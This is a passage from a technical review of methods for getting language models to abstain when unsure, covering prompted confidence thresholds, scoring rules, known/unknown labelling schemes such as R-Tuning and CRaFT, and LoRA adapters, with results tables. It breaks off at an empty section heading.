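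With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B refused fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most refusals at a threshold of 100. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had declined only 4% of the questions when the fifth option was first offered. Their results therefore describe models and prompts that produce refusals.

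Stated penalties have had less effect. Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval, whose prompts set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a stated loss for a wrong answer. They varied the loss from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on HLE, GPQA Diamond and a set of school maths problems. At a loss of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models abstained at nearly the same rate as the loss grew, and adding an instruction to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

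Overconfidence explains only part of this. On HLE, when a wrong answer lost 10 points or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at even a 10-point loss. Only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models scored better on HLE. They still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because they gave too many wrong answers with high confidence.

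*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when a prompt states a penalty. A penalty may be harder to follow than a threshold because the model must first convert it into a threshold. This is only a guess, since the experiments also used different models and questions. Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models did refuse more as the penalty grew.

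### Rewarding abstention in I-CALM

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a request for confidence, a scoring rule and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, in one prompt. In the main test, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer when 2p − 1 is greater than 0.4, or p is above 0.7.

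After each refusal, the researchers made the model guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, a gap of about 44 points. They compared this with a simpler method that asks the model for a confidence level and withholds its least confident answers until the share of questions answered is the same.

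| Model | Coverage | Gap with I-CALM | Gap with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 44 points | 48 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 38 points | 33 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 49 points | 28 points |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% across three models. The individual changes were −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of the average comes from the 78% gain for Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, simply withholding the low-confidence answers worked better.

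Each part of the prompt contributed. Removing the points raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and reduced its gap to 33 points. Removing the request for a confidence level reduced coverage to 25% and the gap to 30 points, so the model declined far more often and was worse at choosing which questions to answer. Removing the principles had a smaller effect.

A further test on GPT-5 mini used extreme payoffs. Raising the loss for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence needed to answer from 70% to above 99%, but the share of wrong answers that the model withheld went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 increased that share to 78%. The model should have abstained every time, since 40 points is more than any answer could earn, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers.

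### One added line against the stated threshold

Moon's main experiment covered 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, these were the version saved after training on example replies, the version saved after training on preferred replies, and the released version.

The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and gives the score for abstaining. Half also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 TriviaQA and PopQA questions on which the models abstained. The last two rows show larger models that Moon added for comparison.

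| Model | Rule alone: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With "I abstain" line: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

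At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when a stricter threshold should have raised it.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, but the larger models could have, and their abstention still rose by only about three points.

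Moon also followed individual questions across thresholds. A model whose confidence in an answer stays fixed may switch from answering to abstaining as t rises, but should never switch back. With the rule alone, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 did so on 40%. The test does not depend on calibration, so overconfidence cannot explain the result. Random variation in the decisions could explain some of it, as could the stated threshold changing the model's confidence.

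In a further experiment, Moon's prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate it. The prompt also showed the model its own answer to the question, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for instance, the model should give the answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

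OLMo 3 responded a little, with its switching point moving from a stated probability of 55% at t = 0.5 to 68% at t = 0.9. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the number in the prompt, so the experiment did not fully isolate their use of the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 even with a real question, but its abstention in the main test hardly followed t. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt will not necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold.

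### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can make the comparison instead. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, corrected its P(True) with isotonic regression, and released the answer only if the corrected score exceeded t. Coverage then cannot rise as t rises. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Gains are relative to abstaining on every question.

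| t | "I abstain" line: coverage | Gain | External threshold: coverage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | +0.025 | 46% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | +0.008 | 17% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | −0.005 | 4% | +0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, where the prompted models withheld many answers worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods were close to zero. When Moon made the two methods answer the same number of questions, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer, so the gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

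These results used labels from the same mixture of questions as the test. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the model answered 29% of the questions with the external threshold at t = 0.75, and scored 0.066 below abstaining on everything. By the coverage formula, only about 52% of those answers were correct, although each had a corrected confidence score above 75%. The "I abstain" line scored 0.071 higher than the external threshold.

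The reverse transfer, from PopQA to TriviaQA, made the threshold too cautious, but it still clearly beat the line at t = 0.5. In both directions P(True) ranked the answers as before, and only the threshold was wrong. An operator can therefore keep using P(True) when the questions change, but needs new labels to set the threshold.

### Training adapters to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train this behaviour into the released OLMo 3 7B, using LoRA adapters of rank 16. The training set had 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each under four instructions: no rule, never abstain, a threshold of t = 0.5, and a threshold of t = 0.9. Under the two thresholds, the target was an answer if the corrected P(True) exceeded t, and "I don't know" otherwise.

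The adapters did not learn a general rule. They answered 31% of the test questions at t = 0.5, but only 17% at t = 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At t = 0.75, also not used in training, they answered 1% and did no better than abstaining on everything. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to that prompt raised the share answered to at least 93%.

One likely reason is that the adapters were trained on only two thresholds, and at t = 0.9 just 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as the target. A second version, trained on four thresholds, behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of the questions at 0.3, 54% at the unseen 0.4, 27% at 0.5 and 19% at the unseen 0.6. It made gains at both unseen values. It still failed a test that Moon had set beforehand, because its decisions at an unseen threshold never matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule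 for a neighbouring one. The request for brevity again made it answer 93% of the questions. This version also had 50% more training examples and only one training run, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

The original recipe worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, whose average score per question, with penalties included, rose from −0.05 to 0.09 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, again in a single run. Moon's failure with OLMo 3 is therefore weak evidence against training in general. *Honesty over Accuracy* builds the penalty into the training rewards, so the model does not have to read a threshold. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, currently outperform a single model that takes the penalty from its prompt.

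### Interpreting a rise in abstention

Moon's controls make it unlikely that small open models abstain because they are weighing their chances of answering correctly. Adding both the scoring rule and the "I abstain" line to a prompt raised abstention from 4% to 91%, but the line alone raised it to 54%. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while a sentence permitting "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

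The count of abstentions can also mislead. Under the rule without the added line, more than a third of the replies that Moon's main grader, a language model, counted as abstentions did not open with a refusal. The grader classified them as not attempting an answer. For one version of OLMo 3 trained for reasoning, this grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple phrase search counted 1%.

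A prompt that makes a model abstain more often may be useful, since the few answers that Moon's checkpoints still gave with the "I abstain" line were right more than 80% of the time. But a rise in abstention doesn't show that the model follows the stated threshold. To test that, an evaluator has to keep the wording fixed, raise only t, and check that questions move from answered to declined and never back. A model that passes this test may still start abstaining at the wrong confidence level. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 every one of them would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

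## How training questions are labelled known or unknown

Fine-tuning can change when a model declines to answer, but it needs examples of declining, and ordinary instruction data contains hardly any. This data pairs requests with good replies, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Every factual question in it comes with an answer, and training makes that answer more likely whether or not the model already knew the fact. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn almost all their facts earlier, in pre-training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about facts it never learned mainly teaches it to guess.

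The researchers therefore sort the training questions by what the model can already answer, and teach it to express doubt about the rest.

### R-Tuning step by step

1. Run the original model once on every training question.
2. Compare each reply with the reference answer. For open questions, a reply counts as correct if its first few tokens contain the reference. Questions answered correctly form the certain set, and the others form the uncertain set.
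3. Write out each question with its reference answer, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Fine-tune the model on these texts, counting only its errors in predicting the answer and the certainty phrase.

Suppose the model gives Porto as a footballer's birthplace, but the reference answer is Braga. The training text then gives Braga as the answer, followed by "I am unsure". The model still trains on the correct answer to every question, including those it got wrong. A variant replaces the answers in the uncertain set with refusals such as "It is impossible to know".

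After training, the main version answers each question and then completes the sentence about being sure. Combining the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer gives a confidence score that an operator can compare with a threshold. The replacement variant either answers or declines.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy at successive cut-offs. On MMLU subjects seen in training, the 13B model scored 69 with their method and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7B model gained only one point. On familiar kinds of question from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the 13B model scored 94 with both methods.

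On the same ParaRel questions, the replacement variant of the 13B model answered 44% and got 87% of those right. The ordinarily fine-tuned model answered everything and got 67% right. Out of all questions, the variant gave 38% correct and 6% wrong answers, against 67% and 33% for ordinary fine-tuning. The variant was much more reliable when it answered, but it gave far fewer correct answers, and the comparison does not adjust for the different shares of questions the two models answered. The paper mentions no adapter, and its learning rate of 0.00002 is typical of training all the weights.

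Zhang, Diao and colleagues also claim that declining is a "meta-skill", which a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. Models they trained on five datasets together had higher average precision on a sixth, HaluEval, than models given ordinary fine-tuning. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained 13B model declined 96% to 98% of questions, while the original model declined 5% to 28% despite being allowed to. Those sets contained no answerable questions, so they could not reveal over-abstention. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a training run in which half the prompts did not ask for refusals. The learned refusals still disappeared when the test prompts did not ask for them.

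### Labelling without reference answers

A second version of R-Tuning sorts questions by how much the model's answers vary. It asks each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and computes the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the ten replies that give answer j. If a model asked for a painter's birthplace answers Lyon five times, Paris three times and Nice twice, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. The method ranks the questions by entropy and labels the top half uncertain.

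This version scored higher than the original in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU. One weakness is that if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers have zero entropy and the question goes into the certain set. Another is that the method always labels half the questions uncertain, whether the model can answer 20% of them or 80%. The sorting needs no reference answers, but the training texts in this experiment still included them.

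### The Idk dataset and preference pairs

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an "I don't know" (Idk) dataset from TriviaQA for Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled ten of the model's replies to each question and labelled it known only if all ten contained the reference answer. The training target for a known question was one of the model's own correct replies, and for any other question it was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

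Fine-tuning on this dataset made the model refuse too often, so they also built preference pairs. They fine-tuned a model on half of the data and sampled its replies to the other half. The pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it explicitly penalises needless refusals.

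The table gives shares of all TriviaQA test questions. By the ten-out-of-ten rule, the original model knew 45% of them.

| Method | Answered correctly | Declined, labelled unknown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

After fine-tuning alone, the model declined to answer about 43% of the questions it knew. These declined questions made up 19% of the test. DPO recovered many of the answers but lost some correct refusals. The paper does not mention an adapter. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses fine-tuning followed by DPO, for questions about images.

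### Making unanswerable questions from answerable ones

A dataset builder can avoid testing the model's knowledge by creating questions that nobody could answer. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, call these unknown questions, but they are unanswerable in the sense used here. The researchers wrote only 20 example pairs, five each for questions that are incomplete, about the future, based on a false premise, or ambiguous. In one pair, a question about the fruit on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy is changed to ask about the animal instead.

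The model then produces its own training data. Following the examples, it rewrites 5,568 answerable questions so that each has one of the four flaws. Prompted with the original question and the type of flaw, it also writes a reply explaining the flaw. It then scores how much each new question and reply differ from the original pair, and the method discards pairs that score 80 or below. The model is fine-tuned on the remaining pairs and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.

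Deng and colleagues score how much each rewritten question differs from the original because the model is bad at judging answerability directly. When they asked it to rate the quality of the new examples instead, detection of unanswerable questions barely improved and sometimes got worse. A rewritten question could differ greatly from the original and still have an answer, though they consider this unlikely.

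With LoRA adapters of rank 8, a setting that limits the size of the trained matrices, Llama 2 7B's average F1 for telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 0.43 to 0.63 on one test and from 0.33 to 0.74 on another, compared with 0.55 and 0.65 for R-Tuning. Each test had only 320 samples. The tuned model's replies also explained what was wrong with the question, which is more useful than a bare refusal. The labels can be used with any model, but they do not identify which ordinary facts a particular model lacks.

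### Sufficient and insufficient passages in US-Tuning

*Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) applied a similar idea to questions about a supplied passage. It started from ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into more specific ones, each with its own passage. It then swapped the passages to create pairs of questions and passages that look related but do not match. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the theory published in 1905.

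The US-Tuning method has two stages. In the first, the model is given a question and a passage and learns from 646 samples to reply only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The second stage restores its ability to answer questions, using 300 samples from another dataset, HotpotQA. Each of these samples adds an instruction about, for example, the tense or length of the answer. GPT-4 wrote the target answers and revised them until they followed every instruction.

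The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on 6,640 questions, half of them with mismatched passages. The prompt told the model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient.

| Training | Sufficient passage: correct | Insufficient passage: declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 58% |
| Stage 1 only | 52% | 84% |
| Stage 1, then HotpotQA without extra instructions | 77% | 21% |
| Both stages | 80% | 93% |

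The third row shows that ordinary data can easily undo a model's training to decline questions it cannot answer. Every HotpotQA sample had an answer, so the instruction to reply "Not Provided" never applied, and the model learned to ignore it. According to Li and colleagues, the extra instructions helped because the model had to follow them to reply correctly.

Li and colleagues used LoRA adapters of rank 8. The full method raised refusals on insufficient passages from 63% to 75% for Mistral and from 74% to 81% for Gemma 2, but the first stage alone had done at least as well. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, went from 3% to 40%, so it still answered most of these questions. The first stage and the test both used mismatched passages from the same dataset, so the method may work less well on other kinds of missing information.

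### Lucky guesses and the pass mark

R-Tuning's main version tests each question only once. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 400. It will get about 100 of those right, and these will go into the certain set, where they make up about one question in seven. Conversely, a question the model can answer will go into the uncertain set if the model gives the right answer in a form that the matching program does not recognise.

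Asking each question ten times almost eliminates lucky guesses, since ten random picks among four options are all correct about once in a million tries. But the researcher then has to choose how many correct answers make a question count as known. Cheng and colleagues require all ten. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of meeting that standard, so most such questions would be labelled unknown, and the model would learn to decline them.

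Cheng and colleagues varied the pass mark for labelling a question as known from one correct reply in ten to ten in ten. Stricter marks led to more refusals and fewer correct answers, but a higher combined total of correct answers and justified refusals. The researchers conclude that a strict mark helps the model separate what it knows from what it does not. However, part of the rise in the combined total may come from the scoring, because a stricter mark also makes more refusals count as justified.

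The scoring rule from the previous section suggests a less arbitrary threshold. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores t, a question should count as known when the model answers it correctly in more than a fraction t of attempts. Training with a single threshold still fixes how heavily errors count, so Cheng and colleagues also merged the datasets for all ten thresholds and put a matching confidence level in each prompt. An operator could then make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. This version's combined total was 75.9%, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning.

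### Similar questions with opposite labels

Labels can also conflict. Suppose a model correctly names the birthplace of one minor footballer and gets a teammate's wrong. The two questions have almost the same internal representation, but training teaches the model to answer one and decline the other. If it can't tell them apart, it may learn to decline both. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this a static conflict and consider it a main cause of over-abstention.

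The conflict rate is the share of questions with a refusal label that closely resemble a question with an answer label. Similarity is measured between the model's final-layer activations, and a refusal question counts as a conflict if its closest match exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.97. Labels based only on correctness produced many conflicts in the models and datasets tested.

The CRaFT method also considers how certain the model is. For multiple-choice questions, it measures certainty from the entropy of the option probabilities. For open questions, it uses the average similarity between ten sampled answers. CRaFT keeps the correctly answered questions with the highest certainty and the wrongly answered ones with the lowest. This makes the two groups easier to separate, but it tends to discard questions the model gets wrong with high certainty. The model therefore gets little training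 in declining these questions, where users are least likely to notice its errors.

### Labels that go out of date

Questions are labelled by what the model could answer before training, but training changes the model. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting mismatch a dynamic conflict. A question the model got wrong before training keeps its "I don't know" label even if the model becomes able to answer it during training, so the rest of training teaches the model to withhold a correct answer.

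In R-Tuning's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy on familiar ParaRel questions from 42% to 67%. Labels made with the original model would therefore mark as uncertain many questions that the model could answer after training.

CRaFT uses a trial run, which Zhu and colleagues call rehearsal training, to check the questions that the model failed. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers reliably, then test the copy on the full training set. If the copy scores higher than the original model on a failed question, they drop that question instead of labelling it "I don't know".

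After the trial run, Llama 3 8B's score rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had scored below 0.5, but on only 12% of such questions in TriviaQA. The two figures measure different things, because the MMLU score is the probability of the correct option, so even a tiny rise counts, while the TriviaQA score is the share of ten replies that are correct. Neither figure is the share of questions that the model newly learned to answer.

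Labels also transfer badly between models. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral 7B instead of its own, the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. With labels made for Baichuan2 7B, it fell to 61.9%. Both sets contained more refusals than Llama 2's own, which accounts for at least some of the loss.

Access to documents also changes the labels, since retrieval may supply a fact that the model never learned. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore bases its refusal labels on what the model can answer with retrieved documents.

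### What CRaFT gained

Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT to a method that labels questions by correctness alone. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters for the multiple-choice questions and all the model's weights for the open-ended ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on the datasets used for training.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 |
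| | Correctness labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0 |
| | Correctness labels | 45.4% | 13.2% | 18.8 |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 21.5 |

CRaFT raised the combined score on both tests but lowered the share of correct answers, as it did for Llama 2 7B. This is odd for a method intended to reduce over-abstention. On MMLU, the model declined an additional 23% or so of the questions compared with correctness labels. Correct answers fell by 10.6 points and wrong ones by 12.0. These refusals were better chosen than random ones, which would have removed about three correct answers for every wrong one.

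The combined score favours this trade. Its geometric definition simplifies to the share of correct answers minus a weight times the share of wrong ones, where the weight is the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the ratio is 66.8/33.1, or about 2, so a wrong answer lowers the score about twice as much as a correct one raises it. CRaFT scores higher than the simpler labels on MMLU whenever the weight is above about 0.9. If errors matter less than that, the simpler labels would be better.

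On MMLU, each filter raised the combined score when used alone, from 20.4 to 27.2 with the certainty filter and to 25.0 with the trial run. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8, because wrong answers increased more than correct ones.

The mix of training examples is another likely cause of over-abstention. Both methods in the table used four refusals for every answer. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied this mix in *Purging the Gray Zone* while keeping the training set at 20,000 examples. Models trained on a larger share of answers gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. A developer would still have to choose the ratio of refusals to answers even if every label were correct.

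### Training only on the clearest cases

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, filters questions using the model's internal activations. They ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a linear probe to predict from its activations which ones it gets right. The probe defines a boundary, w·x + b = 0, where x is the activation vector for a question and w and b are learned. A question's distance from this boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. GeoDe labels each remaining training question as known or unknown by its side of the boundary, and keeps only the 25% farthest from it.

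The probe's labels are poor near the boundary. In the tenth of the data closest to it, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. An and colleagues call this region the "gray zone".

The table compares several ways of choosing training data for Qwen3 8B. The score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for declining. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was not used in training.

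| Training data | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning: one attempt per question | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten correct or ten wrong replies | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Probe labels, no filter | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Probe labels, farthest 25% (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Probe labels, nearest 25% | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Discarding doubtful questions helped however the researchers identified them. Keeping only questions with ten matching results achieved nearly half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning on TriviaQA, without needing access to activations. It also matched or beat a second version of GeoDe, which scored 75.6 and 60.0 and reads the activations after the model has answered. GeoDe's advantage is therefore modest, and the 25% cut-off was the best of five that An and colleagues report on these same tests. Keeping only 6% of the data lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1 because too few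 examples remained. An and colleagues describe their training only as supervised fine-tuning and mention no adapter.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) examines fine-tuning data matched to the model's knowledge. One version, Recall Rewrite, identified far more of the unanswerable questions in three test sets than the others. It also declined to answer most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so it may have identified more of them partly because it was more likely to decline any question.

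## Low-rank adapters that teach a model to decline

Once the training questions have labels, a developer has to decide which of the model's parameters to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA freezes them and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Both methods can use the same examples and loss, so nothing about LoRA is specific to teaching a model to decline. However, an adapter limits how much the model can change, which could either confine the new behaviour or make it harder to learn.

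### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes a vector x, a list of numbers representing the text at one position, and outputs Wx. LoRA adds a second term to that output:

Wx + (α/r)BAx

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r = 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

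A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands those eight back to 4,096. The rank is the size of the intermediate vector, here eight. An adapter of rank 1 can only measure how far x points in one direction and add a fixed vector scaled by the result. An adapter of rank 8 can do this for eight directions, each with its own vector, and full fine-tuning can do it for up to 4,096.

The developer also chooses α, which sets the strength of the addition. Because the formula divides by r, doubling the rank halves the multiplier unless α rises too. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting α to twice the rank. One of the two thin matrices normally starts at zero, which makes BA zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

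Early applications adapted only the query and value matrices in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. At rank 8, this means training about 4.2 million numbers for Llama 2 7B, equal to 0.06% of the model's size. Developers now usually also adapt the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. In a programming experiment, Biderman and colleagues found that adapting attention alone worked worse, and that most of the benefit came from the feed-forward matrices.

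Low-rank adapters mainly save memory. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, training normally keeps a running average of the gradient and of its square for every trained parameter, and frozen weights need neither. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it cut GPU memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of three and the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. Training is not necessarily faster, and Biderman and colleagues found LoRA somewhat slower than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

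*QLoRA* (2023) saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each and converting them to 16 bits for calculations. The adapter trains on top of these compressed weights, so a single GPU can often tune a model with several billion parameters.

After training, the developer can calculate W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original. An operator can instead keep the adapter separate and load it only for some applications. Without the adapter, the model is exactly the original.

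### One training example

Take the minor footballer whose birthplace the model gets wrong. The training target is "I don't know". Suppose the original model gives "Porto" a 30% probability as the first token and "I" only 2%. Once it has written "I", it gives "don't" 60%, and then "know" 90%. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the target tokens' probabilities:

−ln 0.02 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 = 3.91 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 4.53

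Most of the loss comes from the first token, so training acts mainly on the choice between starting a refusal and starting an answer. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is its probability, minus 1 if it is the target. That gives −0.98 for "I" and +0.30 for "Porto". Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the score for "I" rises and the score for "Porto" falls. The gradient passes back through the frozen matrices, but only A and B change.

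If one training step raised the score of the token "I" by 1 and left the other scores unchanged, the probability of that token would rise from 2% to 5.3%, and the loss on it would fall from 3.91 to 2.94. Many such steps can make the refusal the most likely reply.

The adapter applies the same A and B to every other question, so a question with a similar x gets a similar push towards "I don't know". Only training examples with answers counteract this. If some direction in x separates what the model knows from what it does not, the adapter can use it. If no such direction exists, the easiest way to reduce the loss on refusals is to make them more likely on every question.

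A low rank does not prevent this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a test of rank-32 adapters trained on about 700 refusals of harmful requests and no ordinary replies. Across 30 combinations of model and topic, the adapted models refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. These were safety refusals, but the same could happen with adapters trained to say "I don't know".

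### Whether small updates protect other abilities

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and maths, using either full fine-tuning or adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256. After four passes through a set of programming exercises, the rank-16 model solved 36% of test problems and the rank-64 model 42%. Full fine-tuning reached 50% at its best, and rank 256 matched it. The smaller adapters learned less but preserved more of the model's other abilities. On three tests of common sense and school science, the rank-64 model averaged 51% after the programming training, compared with 41% for the fully tuned model.

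The protection against forgetting was weaker when models were trained on maths. After 16 passes through the maths data, the rank-256 model averaged 57% on the same three tests and the fully tuned model averaged 56%. On a broad mixture of chat data, even low-rank adapters learned as much as full fine-tuning and, in longer training, forgot less. How much an adapter reduces forgetting therefore depends on its rank and the training data.

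Teaching a model to decline probably requires less from an adapter than teaching it to program, because the model does not have to acquire new facts or skills. It still has to recognise which questions to decline, and these experiments did not test that.

Wen and colleagues' survey summarises two 2024 studies that trained models to decline. Brahman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made models refuse too much and lose general abilities, and that LoRA eased both problems while still improving abstention. The survey gives no figures, and Brahman and colleagues' benchmark covers unsafe requests as well as incomplete and unanswerable ones. Wolfe and colleagues tuned models with QLoRA in small laboratory experiments, and the models weaker at the task tended to gain more in abstention. A weaker model makes more errors that training can turn into refusals, so this pattern may be weak evidence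 about QLoRA itself.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to LoRA. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on TimeQA, whose questions ask what was true at a given time. Some questions have no answer. For instance, a model should decline to say who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, because her marriage had ended in 1965. LoRA produced more false positives than full fine-tuning and did not correct the overconfidence that fine-tuning had caused. Since the paper counts a correct "No Answer" as a true positive, the false positives were presumably needless refusals.

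The test covered one small model, with rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices only. A poor choice of learning rate can also make LoRA look worse than it is. Biderman and colleagues found that its best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts. Tuning the learning rate for each method raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points to 84.5% and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6 points to 84.1%, a statistical tie.

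The claim that LoRA prevents over-abstention rests mostly on Brahman and colleagues' results, and Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence against it. A convincing test would tune the learning rate for each method, use several LoRA ranks, and compare the models at the same coverage.

### Prompting, steering and adapters on chosen topics

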